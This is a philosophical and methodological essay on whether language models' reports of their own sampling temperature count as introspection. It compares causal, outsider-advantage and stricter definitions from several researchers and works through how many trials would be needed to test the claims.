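The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each judge needs about

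n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. For 70% and 75%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875)/0.0025, or about 1,250. A difference between 70% and 80% needs only about 290 trials, but one between 70% and 72% needs about 8,100. With 324 trials, the number of sentences per model in Song and colleagues' comparison, a tester would detect a difference between 70% and 75% only about 30% of the time.

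Comparing the judges only on the pairs where they disagree takes fewer trials. If both judges see the same pairs and disagree on 20% of them, about 630 pairs are enough to distinguish 70% accuracy from 75%. A pair shown in both orders still counts as one trial, and so does a repeated prompt that produces the same low-temperature text each time, so the test needs hundreds of different prompts.

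## Whether a correct self-estimate counts as introspection

Suppose a model writes a paragraph at T = 1.5 and correctly estimates its temperature as HIGH because the text is disjointed. Comșa and Shanahan would call this introspection, while Song and colleagues would not. Both groups accept that the temperature could have affected the text and that the model based its answer on the text, but they disagree about what introspection requires.

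### A definition based on causes

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. A correct temperature report can qualify because the temperature affects the text and the text influences the report. They call their definition "lightweight" and presume that no conscious experience accompanies the report.

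The definition still excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, it listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, and it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. Temperature avoids this problem because people have no sampling temperature to describe. The tester also sets the temperature anew for each test, so the model can't have learned the current value in training.

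Some correct temperature reports also fail to count as introspection. In Song and colleagues' tests, models asked to write a crazy sentence nearly always reported their temperature as HIGH. This was correct at a high temperature, but if the model would have said the same at T = 0, then the request, not the temperature, caused the answer. Song and colleagues allow that the procedure may nonetheless be sensitive enough to temperature to meet the lightweight definition, but they object that this sensitivity is too easily overridden to be what people normally mean by introspection.

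### Why Comșa and Shanahan drop privileged access

Philosophers have often described introspection as immediate, meaning that nothing outside the mind comes between a person and a mental state, and privileged, meaning that nobody else can know the state in the same way. Comșa and Shanahan require neither property, because many philosophers and psychologists doubt that human introspection works like this. On the rival view, people understand themselves much as they understand others, by interpreting their own behaviour, imagining what they would do, or talking to themselves. A model that interprets its own text does something similar. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on which view is right about people, and allow that models may have more direct access to some states.

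Gemini reasoned about its temperature in the visible response, but Comșa and Shanahan argue that the same reasoning could happen in a hidden monologue, as it does in reasoning models. They compare this to the inner speech people report when they reflect on themselves. Song and colleagues reply that hiding the text makes no practical difference, since a third party could still prompt the model for text and judge the temperature from it.

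Comșa and Shanahan kept the text and the report in one response because any other model could continue the same conversation as if it had written the earlier text. They treat a response as the work of a single entity because models are built and trained to produce complete responses. They add that human memory is also fallible and open to social influence. But treating a response this way is a decision about what to count as one entity, and it doesn't give the network any firmer link to its earlier words.

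### The patient and the thermometer

Song and colleagues' main counterexample to the lightweight definition is a sleeping patient. An experimenter takes the patient's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake and asks whether they have a fever. The patient reads it and answers correctly. The body temperature caused the reading and the reading caused the answer, so the definition would count this as introspection. Intuitively it isn't, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

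They also have a practical objection. Introspection would be valuable in AI because a model could reveal things about itself that outside evaluators can't easily discover. If a model only judges its own text as an outside evaluator would, it doesn't provide that benefit.

Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it reveals an AI's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The outsider must also have no "special knowledge of the situation". Without this condition, no temperature report could qualify, because whoever chose the setting knows it without any computation. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. The elephant test fails because a third party could ask the model for a sentence and judge it just as well with the same amount of computation.

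### Does reading a diary count?

Suppose someone reads last night's diary entry about being unable to stop worrying and reports that they are anxious. If they still are, the report is accurate, and their anxiety caused it through the diary entry. The lightweight definition seems to count this as introspection too.

Comșa and Shanahan might exclude the diary because they say the report should rest on the model's internal activity at the time of reporting. But reading a diary involves internal activity, as does a model's reading of its own sentence. If they required the state to cause the report without a written record in between, they would exclude both the diary and the elephant sentence. They could instead exclude the diary because it is old, but that would not exclude an entry written a minute ago.

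They describe their approach as similar to that of the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who define introspection as representing one's own current mental states in a way that can guide behaviour. But *Missing the Subject* (2025) points out that Kammerer and Frankish say a scientist who works out their own mental state from behavioural data is not introspecting. A model that works out its temperature from the style of its sentence seems to be doing much the same thing.

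Comșa and Shanahan could accept that reading a diary is a minimal kind of introspection. This would fit the view that people know themselves by interpretation. But "introspective" would then mean only that a report is accurate and that the state it describes helped cause it, which is much less than most readers understand by the word.

### Does the answer depend on accidents of cost?

The second definition has the opposite problem, because whether a model counts as introspecting can depend on things unrelated to how it reached its answer. A copy of the model has to process the story, which the original already processed while writing it. The original therefore needs less computation than the copy only if the computation used to write the story isn't counted.

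If the question comes in a second turn, the advantage also depends on whether the service kept the author's stored computations. If it deleted them, the author has to process the story again, like the copy. The answer and the reasoning could be the same either way, so it seems odd for a server's storage policy to decide whether the model introspected. Song and colleagues say that inefficient hardware shouldn't affect the comparison, but repeating a computation takes extra compute on any hardware.

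The result can also change when outsiders improve. If someone trained a small, accurate temperature classifier, a model that previously qualified would no longer qualify, even though the model had not changed.

What the third party is allowed to do matters just as much. If the third party can prompt the model, they could ask for its temperature and repeat the answer. This would be as reliable as the model's own report and take about as much computation, so no model could ever count as introspecting. Song and colleagues can't mean this, so their definition needs to exclude methods that rely on the model's self-report.

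Singh and colleagues raise a related point about an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five features, such as those of a flat or a fridge, and the training data never stated these weights. When asked about the weights in a new conversation, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. An observer could not have worked out the weights from that conversation alone, but could have done so by asking the model for more choices, as the experimenters did.

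The limit on computation matters here because estimating five weights from choices probably takes far more computation than asking the models for them, so their reports might still qualify as introspection. A temperature report has no such advantage when the outsider can judge the same text with a model that uses less computation.

### Is temperature an internal state?

Both sides treat temperature as internal to the model, although the sampler applies it after the network has finished. Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" broadly for processes hidden from the user, and admit that the boundary is blurred. Temperature fits that definition awkwardly, because a developer who sets it already knows it. They also say "internal states" where Kammerer and Frankish say "mental states", to avoid implying consciousness. Their term can include temperature, which few people would call a mental state.

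If "the model" means only the network, its temperature is a fact about its surroundings. Someone who notices an unusual number of typing errors in their own work might correctly conclude that the room had been noisy, but they would have learned about the room. On this reading, neither definition applies to temperature, and the models' failures in Song and colleagues' study are not evidence for or against introspection.

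If "the model" means the whole system, including the sampler, then temperature is internal to it. But the part that answers questions about temperature has no direct connection to that setting. Similarly, a person might infer from their own muddled handwriting that their blood sugar is low. The state is inside them, but they know about it only from evidence that a doctor could also use.

The second reading fits the dispute better, since both sides describe temperature as a parameter of the model. Song and colleagues note that their definition could exclude states that are too "low level", such as the value of a single neuron, but they don't exclude temperature for that reason. Temperature is still a poor choice for studying direct introspection, because the network has no direct access to it.

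### Whose temperature is it?

*Missing the Subject* argues that the lightweight account leaves out what is distinctive about introspection. Its example is a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges, from the text alone, whether they felt confident or anxious while writing. They may often be right, but they are applying a general rule about anxious writing that would work just as well on a stranger's paragraph.

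The paper connects this with an idea from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. People who feel hungry may be wrong about what they feel, but they can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. A model that judges temperature from a text, however, can be wrong about whose temperature it is. In the paper's words, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" In Kind's example, an experimenter types a plain sentence into the response of a model running at a high temperature. The model could correctly judge that the sentence looked like low-temperature text but wrongly attribute the low temperature to itself.

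This is a good reason to deny that temperature reports are introspection in the traditional sense. It is less persuasive against Comșa and Shanahan, who have already set that tradition aside. Philosophers also disagree about whether all introspection is immune to this mistake, as the paper acknowledges. The paper suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text, as Song and colleagues did, but its objection doesn't depend on the result, because the text would be public evidence even if the model that wrote it judged it best.

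It also argues that current models have no persistent subject that could introspect, because a record of the conversation doesn't provide the right kind of psychological continuity. If that is correct, no self-report by a current model is introspective, whether it is about temperature or anything else.

The paper also describes a smart heating system that monitors every room, adjusts itself and sends the readings to its owner's phone. Its reports are accurate and are caused by the states they describe, yet nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a room's temperature isn't a mental state. Comșa and Shanahan can't easily give that reply, since they dropped the requirement that the reported state be mental.

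### Keeping the prompt fixed

Kind proposes a "heavyweight" standard. The tester varies the model's internal state while giving it an identical prompt, including any text already in its response, and the model's one-token report has to match the state each time. Kind concludes that reports of temperature probably can't meet this standard, because the sampler applies temperature after the network has finished its computation. A better target would be a trained habit, such as ending sentences with an ellipsis, which the model would have to identify when asked how its training had changed it.

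However, a temperature report could pass this test by accident, because temperature also affects which token is sampled as the report. Suppose that, at T = 1, the model responds to the fixed prompt with the word LOW with a probability of 30% and with each of 70 words meaning "high" with a probability of 1%. At T = 0.5, it would produce LOW 93% of the time. At T = 2, it would produce LOW 7% of the time and a word meaning "high" the other 93%. The report would usually be correct at both settings, even though the network had done the same computation.

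Comșa and Shanahan require a report to rest on internal activity, which would exclude this case if "internal activity" means activity in the network. Kind's test could also exclude it if the report were sampled at a fixed temperature. The prompt and the way the report is sampled would then be the same in every trial, so the report could not depend on the temperature being tested.

The forum post *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* raises the narrower concern that an experimenter's intervention may change an internal state and also cause an accurate report of it by a route that doesn't depend on that state. This would happen if the model read the new temperature in a log entry. It would not happen with the elephant sentence, because the temperature itself influences the words the model then judges. A temperature report could therefore avoid this objection and still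 fail Kind's test.

### Reports that don't go through the text

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to have that dependence not run through the model's sampled output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it. A temperature estimate based on the model's own text fails the third condition, however accurate it is. Lindsey prefers Song and colleagues' definition to the lightweight one because the lightweight one would count a model reading its own transcript as introspection.

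These two stricter definitions can still classify the same temperature estimate differently. Suppose a model compared each word it had written with its stored predictions, and used the mismatches to estimate its temperature better than any outsider could with the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues would count this as introspection. Lindsey's third condition, read literally, would exclude it, because the model's report would still depend on the temperature only through the sampled words.

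One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models can compare the words in their responses with their earlier internal activity. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the activations before that word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, so it was apparently checking the word against that earlier activity. Nobody has shown that a model uses this ability to judge its temperature.

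Singh and colleagues would not consider even a clear advantage over outsiders enough. They require the model to represent its own state as a state, and a simple mechanism could give correct answers without doing so. For example, a circuit might make the word HIGH more likely whenever surprising tokens accumulate. However, they apply this requirement to claims that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own activations. They accept that introspection by inference is easier to achieve, which leaves room for Comșa and Shanahan's weaker notion. They offer no direct test for their requirement.

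*Me, Myself, and π* defines introspection as a model's hidden reasoning about how it would respond, as distinct from simulating those responses in text. With the elephant prompt, the model writes text and reasons from it, so a correct answer wouldn't count as introspection under this definition. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* requires reports to be accurate and to arise from the process they describe, which is much closer to the lightweight definition. But in its experiments, the model reports in a separate conversation so that it can't read its earlier answers. Under those conditions, a model asked about the temperature of an earlier text would have to guess without evidence.
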